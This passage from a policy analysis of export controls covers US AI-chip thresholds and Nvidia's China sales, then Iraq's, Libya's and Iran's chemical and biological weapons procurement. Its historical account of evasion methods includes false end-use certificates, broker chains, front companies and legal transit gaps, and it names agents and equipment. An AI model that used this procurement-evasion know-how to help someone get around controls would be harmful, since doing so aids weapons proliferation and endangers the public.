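### Chips designed to fit the limit

The first American thresholds were looser than the second. In October 2022 BIS required a licence only for AI chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, by a formula much like TPP, and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. BIS had good reason to consider link speed, because a large training run spreads its calculations over thousands of chips that must constantly share results, and slow links leave them idle.

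Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic intact, cut the speed of its links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, and sold it in China as the H800. It made the A800 from the H100's predecessor, the A100, in the same way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies, estimates that customers there bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS closed the gap, together equivalent to roughly 155,000 H100s. ChinaTalk describes both chips as barely downgraded and blames the design of the controls, which seems fair. If a rule covers only chips that exceed both of two limits, sellers have an incentive to reduce whichever capability customers will miss least.

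The 2023 thresholds did much better by their own measure. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s, by April 2025. Nvidia had to ship about thirteen times as many H20s as H800s to deliver less than twice the arithmetic capacity. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described the H20 as "designed specifically for the China market" in *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

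Buyers also care about a chip's memory, which TPP does not count. A language model produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's weights again for each one, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. ChinaTalk judges that the H20, though weak in H100e terms, is arguably the better chip for running already-trained models. BIS had set its limits with training in mind, while more and more of the world's computing went into answering users, and the H20 suited that work.

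Whether the sale of such chips is a failure of the controls depends on what the controls are for. Nvidia argues that shutting it out of China helps its rivals there win developers who would otherwise write software for its chips. On that view, weakened chips are worth selling because they keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia. But if the aim is to reduce the total computing power in China, 1.5 million weakened chips are still a substantial addition.

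### The H20: licence, reversal and refusal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its links to other chips, or a combination of the two, so officials had noticed that TPP left these properties out. The government did not first change the published thresholds, so a chip that complied with them immediately needed a licence. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the change, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

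The administration reversed itself in July, and the first licences followed in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue, an unusual condition for an export licence, but they never wrote it into a regulation. By then the Chinese government had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained hidden vulnerabilities, which discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, and the large orders Nvidia hoped for did not come. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, the licences brought in about $60 million, little more than 1% of what the company had earned from the same chip in about ten weeks that spring.

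Export controls are designed for buyers who want the goods. The US government relented on H20 sales to China, but the Chinese government still resisted them, so sales after August 2025 reflect Chinese policy more than American licensing.

### The H200: approval without many deliveries

The H200 is a more consequential case because Nvidia never reduced its performance to meet export limits. It has the same processing power as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 limit, and its memory is larger and faster. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the government kept the threshold unchanged but began to review applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, subject to security conditions.

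The terms were awkward because, according to Nvidia's annual report, each H200 has to be inspected in the United States before it goes to China, and since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. Nvidia received its first licence in February. Washington eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Deliveries started slowly. Nvidia had earned nothing from the licences by late April, and in mid-July Jeffery Kessler of BIS said that shipments had begun in very limited numbers. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was also approving imports case by case and that companies had to keep most of their American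 allowances outside the mainland. James understood these allowances to be up to 100,000 chips per company.

The best figures come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Reuters had also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

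Those numbers are hard to reconcile. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $2.4 billion would pay for perhaps 100,000 of them. Either most of the Hong Kong stock is outside Nvidia's reported sales to China, or the stock is smaller than Reuters heard. An H200 is worth about one H100e, and ChinaTalk estimates that all the foreign AI chips China had legally bought before the H200 add up to about 460,000 H100e. If Reuters' figure is right, Beijing could more than double that total by letting in the Hong Kong stock. American licensing officers, who spent the first half of 2026 deciding whom to approve, no longer have much say in whether Beijing admits the chips.

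### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has grown somewhat impatient with these reversals. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. One Blackwell chip, the B200, has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. China's government objected within days. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) treats the act and the bill's two other China measures, one of them on fabrication tools, together as a new escalation.

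The act had not become law by 5 December 2026, but it was close. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed, since leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass them by the end of the year. His *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) presents the act as a safeguard against "future backsliding", since the administration can loosen its own rule but cannot repeal a statute.

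The act would leave the H200 open to case-by-case licensing, so it wouldn't settle the argument over that chip. It would also fix its terms in law while the products keep changing. Nvidia says it brings out a new chip architecture every year, and Rubin follows Blackwell in that sequence. If the ban starts around the new year and lapses after 18 months, Blackwell will be well behind the newest chips by the time China can buy it.

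### How lists age

A fixed numerical threshold tends to cover more products over time because chips get faster. A TPP of 4,800 distinguished specialised data-centre hardware in 2022, but a gaming card reached it a year later. If BIS never raised the limit, it would eventually require licences for ordinary office computers.

Lists of machinery have more trouble with new kinds of equipment. Biotechnology companies have moved much of their work from steel tanks, which they sterilise between batches, to disposable plastic ones. A list that defined fermenters and filters only by their ability to withstand sterilising would have missed the newer designs. The Australia Group's 2025 list avoids this in several places by naming single-use equipment alongside the older kind. It also covers machines that assemble long stretches of DNA and the software that designs genetic sequences for them.

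Peptide synthesisers, which build short protein-like molecules automatically, show how long it can take to add an item to the control list. Laboratories have used them for decades. BIS asked for public comments on controlling them in September 2022, and the American control took effect a little over two years later, on 23 December 2024, in a rule that carried out changes agreed by the Australia Group. That is about as long as the gap between the Salisbury attack and the listing of the Novichok precursors. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the same rule also added a precursor and a toxin and revised the entries for toxic gas monitors and centrifugal separators.

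The need for consensus is only one reason for such delays. Brockmann adds that the Group meets at most twice a year and rarely has the attention of senior politicians. Some members hesitate because they want to support research or fear losing business, and members may disagree about how dangerous a new technology is. The hardest obstacle is that a list entry needs measurable features, and those of a young technology are still changing, so an early entry may describe a machine that nobody will be selling in three years. Many governments therefore prefer to brief researchers and companies and to rely on catch-all controls until the technology settles. Brockmann also credits the Group with publishing the factors it weighs when deciding whether to list an item, which lets outsiders guess what may come next.

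BIS can change its controls without other countries' agreement. It rewrote the chip thresholds after twelve months and stopped H20 exports with a notice to one company, Nvidia. Requiring consensus would have prevented BIS from acting so quickly, but it would probably also have prevented the reversal of the H20 decision three months later, which left Nvidia's customers unable to plan. Consensus also adds a delay after members agree, because each must write the change into its own law. Until all of them have done so, a machine that needs a licence in one member country can be exported from another without one.

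## Denial and delay: what the controls did to Iraq's programmes

A control list is useful only if it changes what a weapons programme achieves. Iraq is the best documented case because UN inspectors spent years after the 1991 Gulf War working out what it had bought. They searched ministry and bank files, read serial numbers off machines, questioned people from senior managers to truck drivers, and compared what they found with sales data from the suppliers' governments.

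Controls can affect a programme in four ways. Denial keeps a capability from a state for good, and delay makes it arrive later. Controls can also add cost, so that the programme spends more money and effort on the same goods, or lower quality, so that it uses worse equipment or makes a worse product. A state that pays double for a chemical but receives it on time bears only the extra cost. Investigators can find a higher price in bank records and a refused order in a supplier's files. Delay is harder to establish, because they have to estimate when the programme would have succeeded without the controls.

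### Open purchases before 1984

In the early 1970s Iraq began to modernise its industry and armed forces together, and its oil income made it a welcome customer. *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) is the fullest official account of what it bought. It was published by the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), the second of the two bodies that inspected Iraq. UNMOVIC found that between the mid-1970s and 1990 more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided major items that went directly into the chemical, biological and missile programmes. About 80 branches of foreign banks handled the transactions, and dozens of shipping companies helped deliver the goods. Only some of the suppliers knew what the goods were for.

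No international controls on dual-use chemical or biological goods existed at the time, so Iraqi officials could sign a contract with a manufacturer and wait for delivery. Foreign contractors designed most of the plants in which Iraq made chemical agents, although not as weapons plants. Iraq also imported the great majority of its processing equipment and about 95% of the precursors it turned into agents.

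Iraq's buyers operated as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, a plausible cover because the country's farms did need pesticides. The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra*, a 1988 newspaper investigation, traced four small chemical plants at the main production site, near the town of Samarra, to the West German firm Pilot Plant. It also found that a Belgian factory owned by the American company Phillips Petroleum had shipped 500 tonnes of a mustard gas precursor to Iraq in 1983. Belgium required no licence for that sale.

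Iraq also imported skill. According to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*, many Iraqi weapons scientists had earned doctorates at the Chemical Warfare Academy in Moscow in the 1970s, and Egyptian scientists helped them progress quickly. The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) adds that the Iraqi scientists took much of their basic information from journals, patents and conferences, then filled the gaps with their own laboratory work. By the end of 1984 Iraq had produced hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents.

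Export controls therefore reached a programme that already had its main plants and trained staff. They could no longer deny Iraq chemical weapons altogether, and could at most restrict the chemicals and replacement equipment the plants needed.

### Licences, refusals and Iraq's response

The first interruptions came in 1984. Phillips turned down a second order as large as the first after reports that Iraq was using mustard gas, and Dutch officials persuaded the trading firm that had arranged the 1983 sale to stop further shipments. In March, customs officers at Kennedy Airport in New York impounded about 500 kilograms of a nerve agent precursor addressed to a "Ministry of Pesticides" in Baghdad and held it until the US government had formally banned such exports. Licensing explains only part of this, since Phillips had its reputation to consider and the customs officers acted before the ban.

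UNMOVIC reported that by the late 1980s Iraq's chemical programme was short of precursors and production equipment because of the new controls. Its biological programme had failed to buy fermenters for a new plant. A separate regime for missile technology, founded in 1987, had slowed work on a two-stage missile that Iraq was developing with a foreign partner. Iraq acknowledged that the controls had "significantly affected" all three programmes.

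That acknowledgement needs some care. A longer version of the same account, UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, draws on a declaration Iraq gave the inspectors in December 2002. The United States was then threatening to invade, so Iraqi officials had an obvious motive to make their old programmes look weak. The specific failures are still more believable than the general phrase, because a supplier can confirm that it never delivered a particular machine.

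Iraq responded to the controls by buying through chains of brokers and trading companies, some of which used false end-use certificates naming buyers in other countries. It moved much of its purchasing to countries that had no controls or did not fully apply them. It tried to stockpile some goods, expecting supply to get worse. It also tried to buy foreign companies to own technology it could not license.

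Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors through intermediaries, and in one case several hundred tonnes of a single important chemical came in under a false certificate. In *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors* (2008), the chemical and biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker reconstructs part of this trade from the records of a Dutch trial and describes how the businessman Frans van Anraat acted as a middleman for Iraq's purchases during the war.

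The 1,000 tonnes are evidence of leakage, but they were probably well under half of what Iraq bought. After the 1991 war, Iraq still had more than 3,000 tonnes of precursors for the UN to destroy, besides everything it had already turned into weapons. Iraq must have bought much of the rest through ordinary purchases, either before the controls or from sellers they did not reach.

The extra cost is the best supported of the four effects. Each additional intermediary and foreign bank account added to the price, and UNMOVIC judged the increase significant, though it gave no figure. In 1988 a Dutch Foreign Ministry spokesman told the Christian Science Monitor that buyers who used to come directly to Europe now had to go through suppliers in second, third or fourth countries. But higher prices were unlikely to stop Iraq's chemical programme, which probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars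 and had the backing of a government at war.

Weak enforcement limited the burden of the controls. West Germany began to require licences for chemical plants and parts in 1984, but Pilot Plant's owners challenged the rule and won in a Kassel court. The government appealed, and four years later exporters still could not be sure the rule was valid. A small Hamburg trading firm sold Iraq more than $11 million worth of equipment, along with tonnes of chemicals, between 1984 and 1987. Its lawyer said the managers knew they needed permission but shipped without it because a licence could take twelve months. By 1988 the Christian Science Monitor could find only one Western company that had been prosecuted for breaking chemical export laws, a Dutch trader that paid a fine of about $50,000.

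A licence requirement did not always lead to a refusal, either. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study of American exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990, found that the Commerce Department had approved sensitive equipment for Iraqi nuclear, chemical and missile sites. The department approved one sale even though the exporter was suspected of nuclear smuggling and the buyer had said it intended to work on rocket bodies. Iraq's experience is thus a test of new and patchy controls, and stricter ones might have done more.

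### Output under the controls

If the controls had cut off the chemical programme's supplies, its output should have fallen. Iraq later declared how much agent it had put into bombs, shells and missile warheads each year, and the United Nations published the figures. They add up to the following totals.

| Year | Chemical agent filled into munitions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 230 |
| 1984 | 311 |
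| 1985 | 114 |
| 1986 | 324 |
| 1987 | 1,174 |
| 1988 | 917 |
| 1989 | No large-scale production or filling |
| 1990 | 249 |

The amount of agent Iraq filled into munitions fell by almost two-thirds in 1985, the first full year of controls. A sudden shortage of precursors could have caused the drop, but so could a change in military demand, and the UN did not explain it. If there was a shortage, it did not last. Iraq filled about ten times as much agent in 1987 as in 1985, and about five-sixths of the total for all years came after the first Western controls.

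Iraq stopped producing chemical agents in 1989 because it had little reason to make more. It had agreed a ceasefire with Iran in August 1988, and its agents did not keep well. Export controls had also tightened in the late 1980s, so it would be easy to credit them with the effect of the ceasefire.

The CIA's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*, written in August 1990, the month Iraq invaded Kuwait, took a much less favourable view of the controls than the UN inspectors later did. The agency judged that Iraq had "little difficulty" obtaining the raw materials for wartime production. It noted that precursor imports had fallen sharply by 1990, but thought this was probably because demand was low, stocks were large and Iraqi plants would soon start up.

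Both accounts may be partly right. The CIA was describing the war years, and production figures from those years support its account, while the UN inspectors placed the shortages in the late 1980s. The CIA and the inspectors probably also saw different evidence. An intelligence agency can detect shipments that arrive, but it may never hear about orders that suppliers quietly turn down, which the Iraqi buyers would remember.

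The CIA's figures also call for caution, because the agency seems to have overestimated how well the programme was doing. It believed Iraq was making about 2,000 tonnes of agent a year by the end of the war. Iraq declared about 3,850 tonnes for the whole decade, of which it put about 3,300 into munitions. Even if Iraq had made all of the remaining 550 tonnes in 1987, its best year, output that year would have been only about 1,700 tonnes. The inspectors could not fully verify these declarations, because Iraq said it had destroyed the production records.

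The controls' effect on quality is harder to judge, because Iraq clearly struggled during the war to make chemical agents pure enough to store for long. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, Rolf Ekéus, who led the first UN inspection body, believed that this failure led Iraq to halt production and work instead on being able to restart it quickly and send fresh weapons straight to the front. But the United Nations traced the poor quality of some agents to the years before the end of 1984, when Iraq could still buy almost anything it wanted. The controls did not cause the problem, although they may have made it harder to fix.

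The poor quality of Iraq's chemical weapons made it more vulnerable to controls. An army that cannot store its weapons needs a fresh supply of precursors whenever it wants to fight, so an interruption would hurt it sooner. That may be one reason Iraq bought more chemicals than it needed and wanted to make its own.

### The fermenters for Al Hakam

The clearest refusal of equipment concerned the biological programme, which was smaller and started later. Iraq had first attempted one in the 1970s, at a research centre on the Salman peninsula south of Baghdad. Iraq blamed the failure of that attempt partly on inadequate facilities and equipment, but the inspectors wrote in UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* that the staff were well qualified and that poor direction was the likelier cause. Better equipment would probably not have saved the project. The government closed the institute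 and imprisoned some employees for exaggerating their achievements.

The second attempt began in 1985 with a small group at the Samarra complex. Late that year the group bought bacterial samples and laboratory and pilot-scale equipment from foreign suppliers without apparent trouble. In 1987 the project moved to an organisation controlled by the security services, and its managers soon wanted large-scale production. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* describes what followed.

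Between March and December 1988 Iraq built a dedicated production site called Al Hakam in the desert west of Baghdad. It looked abroad for large fermenters that year, but the would-be suppliers could not get export licences from their governments, which also refused licences for special drying equipment. According to UNMOVIC, members of the Australia Group introduced licensing for dual-use biological equipment in the later 1980s. Each government decided its own cases.

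Iraq then moved to Al Hakam a line of fermenters from a veterinary research laboratory at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, and equipment from a plant at Al Taji built to make protein from microbes. The veterinary laboratory had bought its fermentation line in 1983, before the controls, and the protein plant had been operating since the late 1970s. Al Hakam began to produce botulinum toxin early in 1989 and anthrax in 1990.

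The export refusal kept the new machines out of Iraq, as intended, but probably didn't delay the programme much. Builders finished the site in December 1988, and production started within months. New fermenters ordered in 1988 might well have arrived later than the second-hand ones.

The loss of capacity may have mattered more. The new machines would have added to the veterinary laboratory's fermenters, and Iraq evidently wanted more capacity. After invading Kuwait, it took over two more civilian sites to increase production. One was a foreign-built plant that made vaccine for foot-and-mouth disease. Iraq stopped making vaccine there, which harmed its farmers because the disease was endemic. How much more agent the new fermenters would have produced is unknown.

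A stricter rule in 1988 would not have affected the fermenters already in Iraq, and stricter rules in 1983 might not have kept them out. A veterinary laboratory in a farming country has a good reason to want fermenters, so an official who examined that order would have had little reason to refuse it. A UK Parliament briefing on the programme noted that reliable fermenters were by then available "off the shelf" and that Iraq had diverted equipment already installed in civilian facilities. Checks on goods after delivery might have caught the diversion, but the UN set up such monitoring only after the 1991 war.

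The drying equipment is better evidence of lasting harm to the programme. Iraq said its drying research made no progress because it could not get the machines, and it filled its biological warheads and bombs with liquid agent. No civilian plant in Iraq seems to have had a suitable replacement. This is the one case in the Iraqi record where a refused licence appears to have lowered the quality of the weapon, though the evidence is Iraq's own account. The effect may also have been only a delay, since the inspectors believed Iraq's drying capabilities improved after 1992.

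The controls seem to have led Iraq to hide its weapons work more carefully. The presence of foreign contractors at Samarra had helped to expose the site's purpose, and governments restricted trade as a result. Iraq then built Al Hakam without any foreign companies and ordered equipment under the names of other organisations. Western intelligence agencies did not identify the site before the 1991 war, and coalition aircraft never bombed it. UN inspectors visited in September 1991 and found it suspicious, but Iraq did not admit what it had produced there until July 1995. Several governments had learned from the refused licence applications that someone in Iraq wanted large fermenters, but this did not lead them to the site.

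### Home-made precursors

Iraq also tried to stop depending on foreign chemical suppliers. According to the CIA, it began this effort after the United States and other Western countries started to control precursors, and broke ground on three plants near Habbaniyah, west of Baghdad, in 1984. The agency judged that by 1993 the plants would use domestic raw materials to supply nearly all the precursors Iraq needed for large-scale production of nerve agents. Work on mustard gas precursors was less advanced. The CIA thought that the finished plants would also free equipment at Samarra to make more agent, and could double wartime capacity to about 4,000 tonnes a year. It also predicted that Iraq would no longer have to worry about embargoes on most essential precursors. That prediction appears in a fuller version of the assessment, which The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents,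 obtained in 2019.

The same document also contains evidence that Iraq was in less of a hurry than this suggests. All three plants looked complete from the outside by October 1986 but were inactive. Construction restarted at one in late 1987 and at another in October 1989, while the third stayed idle. None of them was therefore supplying Iraq in 1987, when it filled more munitions than in any other year, and imports must have supported nearly all of the wartime expansion. Iraq may have been getting enough chemicals from abroad to postpone its own plants, or it may have been unable to get the equipment to finish them. The first explanation would suggest that the controls were failing to stop chemicals, and the second that they were holding back equipment.

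The United Nations dated Iraq's main push to make its own precursors to the years after 1988 and recorded that the 1991 war interrupted it. The controls gave Iraq a reason to make its own. CIA analysts thought that Iraq wanted self-sufficiency so that it would never again face an embargo like the one during the Iran-Iraq War. An American intelligence summary from August 1990, GulfLINK's *Iraq-The Chemical Power in the Middle East* (1990), also warned that Iraq could become a supplier to other countries under embargo. Had that happened, the controls on Iraq would have helped to create a new source for other countries' programmes.

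Seth Carus, a researcher at the Washington Institute, a Middle East policy centre, argued in *The Genie Unleashed* (1989) that Iraq's willingness to spend heavily on chemical and biological weapons made supply controls "increasingly irrelevant", and he called for new responses. He had good evidence for chemical weapons, since Iraq had expanded that programme after the war despite the controls. But "irrelevant" is too strong for the biological programme, because governments had refused to supply large fermenters only months before, though Carus may not have known this.

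Carus still supported export controls after the 1991 war. In *Preventing Iraq's Rearmament*, he welcomed signs that the Australia Group might extend its controls from precursors to chemical production equipment, and he wanted other countries to adopt similar rules. In 1988 a Western diplomat had told the Christian Science Monitor that equipment was the "soft spot" of the international controls. When Iraq could not buy a chemical, it bought the equipment to make it.

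### Iraq without the controls

If no government had imposed controls in 1984, Iraq would have bought its precursors directly and more cheaply, and might have filled more munitions in 1985. The war would probably not have gone very differently. Iraq used gas on a massive scale in its successful offensives of 1988 with the controls in force, and its earlier use was limited partly by military problems. The CIA blamed the poor results of early attacks on bad technique, such as releasing gas when the wind was blowing towards Iraqi troops, and thought that Iraq improved after it let lower-level commanders decide when to use chemical weapons.

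Without the controls, Iraq's biological programme would have had new fermenters and drying equipment, and possibly a larger stock of agent by the 1991 war. Nobody can quantify this difference, because the inspectors never established how much Iraq would have produced with the machines it failed to buy.

Without the controls, Iraq might also have been slower to make its own precursors, since buying them would have remained easier. The delay is therefore hard to measure, because the controls held the programme back in some years and gave it a reason to become independent in later ones. An evaluator in 1986 would have found Iraq paying more for its chemicals, but by 1995, if no war had intervened, Iraq might no longer have needed to import most of them.

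Licensing officials had more reason to refuse Iraq than most buyers, because after the UN report of March 1984 they all had reason to know that it was using chemical weapons. The same rules would probably have stopped much less if they had been applied in 1979 to an apparently ordinary buyer of pesticide equipment, because officials could identify a suspicious buyer only after someone else had found the evidence.

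The precursor plants never reached the output that the CIA expected, because the Gulf War began in January 1991, about two years before the agency expected Iraq to finish them. Coalition bombing and UN inspectors then stopped the plants, which the licence refusals had not done. If the controls slowed the plants, the delay was valuable because the war came before Iraq could complete them.

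## Gaps between suppliers: Libya, Iran and Syria

When licensing made Western chemicals harder to get, Iraq moved some of its buying to countries without controls, where the sellers usually broke no law. These sales used a regime gap, which is a difference between national laws, or a supplier outside the controlling group, that lets a barred buyer trade lawfully or nearly so. A smuggler, by contrast, breaks an existing law, for example by writing a false destination on a customs form, and can be arrested if caught. A seller who uses a gap may be breaking no law, so extra customs officers will not stop him unless a government first changes the law.

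Libya, Iran and Syria all built chemical weapons programmes on foreign purchases, and each relied on a different mixture of gaps and smuggling.

### The plant at Rabta

In the mid-1980s Libya began to build a chemical complex near Rabta, south of Tripoli. It called the plant Pharma 150 and said it would make medicines. German intelligence analysts who later saw the building plans noticed that the doors and windows were airtight and that the plant was unusually large for the two medicines it was meant to produce. The plans for the metalworks on the same site showed equipment for making hollow bodies, probably shells and bombs.

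The most important supplier was Imhausen Chemie, a firm in south-western Germany. According to a West German government report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1989), Imhausen signed a 32.4-million-mark contract in November 1984 to supply Pen Tsao, a Hong Kong company, with technical data, processes and production documents for a chemical plant. Pen Tsao belonged to Imhausen's own network of firms. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation Mechanisms Behind the Imhausen/Rabta Affair*, describes how Imhausen built a real factory, also called Pharma 150, on a Hong Kong industrial estate as cover for the one in Libya.

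IBI, a company owned by the businessman Ihsan Barbouti, placed orders and paid bills for the project, partly from an office in Frankfurt. Cross Link, a trading company in Antwerp, arranged transport. In February 1986 it apparently sent building materials and chemicals to Tripoli on a ship that had declared Hong Kong as its destination when it left Hamburg. Investigators suspected Cross Link's owner of falsifying the freight papers, so this chain included some smuggling. But Belgium required no licence for sensitive chemicals passing through its ports, and its officials accepted "Destination sea" on transit papers, a phrase meant for cargoes such as crude oil that may change owner during the voyage. In 1989 the police arrested two Belgian shippers for fraud and forgery. Belgian law gave prosecutors no way to charge them with supplying Libya.

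Some companies further down the chain seem not to have known what they were helping to build. Toshiba supplied a power station, believing that Libya was building a desalination plant. Salzgitter Industriebau, a West German state-owned company, said its pipes and electrical equipment were for a pharmaceutical plant, but it later emerged that Salzgitter had held several meetings with Imhausen about the construction in Libya.

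### How Bonn missed it

West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, reported as early as April 1980 that Libya might be developing a chemical weapons plant with the help of East and West German experts. From 1983 it wrongly suspected Abu Kammash, on the coast, and it withdrew that assessment only in October 1988. Zanders suggests that the mistake may have made the West German government slower to act on Rabta.

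A much better lead arrived in July 1985, when the West German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen's Hong Kong project was really meant for Libya. The economics ministry asked the export licensing office whether Imhausen had applied for a licence, and learned that Imhausen had not. The BND saw no significance in the tip's one technical clue, and the inquiry ended. In May 1988 the American embassy handed over a paper naming Imhausen among the firms that had helped Libya obtain pumps and chemical reactors. Officials checked the licence files again and found nothing. They put off an audit because the paper was too vague, then checked the files a third time in October.

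These checks could not have found much. In November 1984, the month of Imhausen's contract, the ministry had ordered the licensing office to refer every application to export chemical plant to Libya. The order was sensible, but it worked only if an application named Libya. An exporter that needed no licence, or evaded the requirement, would have no such application on file, so the checks could not distinguish it from an innocent company.

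Chancellor Helmut Kohl first learned of Imhausen's possible role on 20 October 1988. The director of the CIA briefed him in Washington on 15 November, and three days later Kohl told his security council that if existing laws were not enough, West Germany would have to pass new ones. The American government, frustrated by the slow pace, made the dispute public shortly before an international conference on chemical weapons opened in Paris in January 1989.

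By then customs investigators had spent five months looking for an offence. They worked covertly because they did not think they had grounds for a search warrant. An informant led them to boxes of IBI's material, which included many brochures for plumbing and air conditioning, and a dozen of the boxes contained shoes and rubbish from a move. The goods they could trace, such as wall panels and windows, needed no licence. An audit of Imhausen finally confirmed the sale of know-how to Hong Kong, but the auditors concluded that it had needed no licence either.

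West German law had three relevant gaps. A company needed a licence to export know-how only if the customer was in the Eastern bloc. A German engineer who helped build a chemical weapons plant abroad committed no crime. A German trader could buy listed goods in one foreign country and sell them in another without a licence, as long as the goods never entered Germany and the buyer was not in the Eastern bloc, South Africa or Namibia.

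The limits of the law were unclear even to the people applying it. In its 1989 report, the government said that an electronic control unit supplied by Imhausen had not needed a licence at the time, even for Libya. But prosecutors thought that sending such a unit to Libya without a licence could have been an offence, according to a later government answer published by the Bundestag. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced Imhausen's managing director to five years in prison for export and tax offences, so some of the trade was illegal.

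The West German government had a reasonable defence against its American critics. The 1984 licensing rule that Pilot Plant had challenged in court applied to any chemical plant "suitable" for making chemical weapons, whereas the old rule had covered only specially designed equipment. The government said that no other country had such a control and that the United States did not control most exports of this kind. Libya still found its main supplier in West Germany, which had the strictest rules on chemical equipment, because those rules did not cover the drawings.

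The exposure probably hurt Libya more than export licensing had. In January 1989 German and American experts agreed that Libya could neither repair the damage from a recent accident at the plant nor finish building it without outside help. In March 1990 American officials estimated that Rabta had made up to 30 tonnes of mustard gas. The BND thought the Libyans were using makeshift methods that had badly corroded their equipment, and it doubted that they could make nerve agents. In 1987 it had passed on an estimate that the plant would produce one to three tonnes of nerve agent a day. At that rate, 30 tonnes would have taken at most a month. Libya declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004.

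### From lists to catch-all controls

According to Brockmann, the Rabta affair led to significantly stronger export controls on chemical weapons and precursors. The German cabinet adopted its plan on 15 February 1989. The plan extended licensing for sensitive know-how, and for trade in listed goods that never passed through Germany, to all countries outside the OECD, a group of industrial democracies. Companies would have to notify the authorities of certain chemical, biological and nuclear business before they applied to export anything. Customs would start examining export declarations, which had until then gone mainly to the statistics office.

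The most radical proposal was to make it a crime for any German to take part in making chemical or biological weapons, or to "promote" it, even entirely abroad. The penalty would be two to fifteen years in prison. The ban would not depend on a list of controlled goods, so a supplier of ordinary windows would break the law if he knew they were for a weapons plant.

The same reasoning applies to catch-all licensing controls. In July 1985 officials had a name and a suspected destination for Imhausen's project, but no power to demand a licence application. With a catch-all, they could have told Imhausen that its Hong Kong contract needed approval. They would still have had to believe the tip, and the BND did not believe it at the time.

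Rabta was only one source of the idea of catch-all controls. A US Commerce Department speech, *"Catch All" Controls*, traces the American version to the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods in its weapons programmes. The department also wanted to offset the relaxation of other controls after the Cold War. The European Union's first common export control rules, adopted in 1994, included a catch-all clause, according to the timeline *Historical Background Export Control Development*. The Australia Group committed all its members to catch-all controls in 2002, seventeen years after its first meeting.

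The German reform was slow. The government missed its own deadline of 1 January 1990, and Zanders reports accusations that the governing parties were deliberately delaying the bill. It became law that autumn, almost two years after Kohl's promise. The licensing office was also understaffed, with about 80 people to review some 80,000 applications a year.

Germany tightened its controls again in 1992, but many of the prosecutions that followed the scandals came to nothing, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium*. Green members of parliament alleged, in a question printed in the Bundesregierung's *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996), that three Germans had sent Siemens control systems to Libya between 1990 and 1993 through a network of companies.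 The systems were supposedly for a second plant, in tunnels near Tarhuna. If the allegation was right, the reform had not ended German supplies to Libya, but the suppliers now had to break the law and risk prison.

### Iran: from Western brokers to Asian suppliers

American intelligence dates Iran's chemical weapons programme to 1983 and describes it as a response to Iraq's gas attacks. *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* (2019), published by the Wisconsin Project's Iran Watch website, pieces together the programme's foreign purchases, mostly from American government statements.

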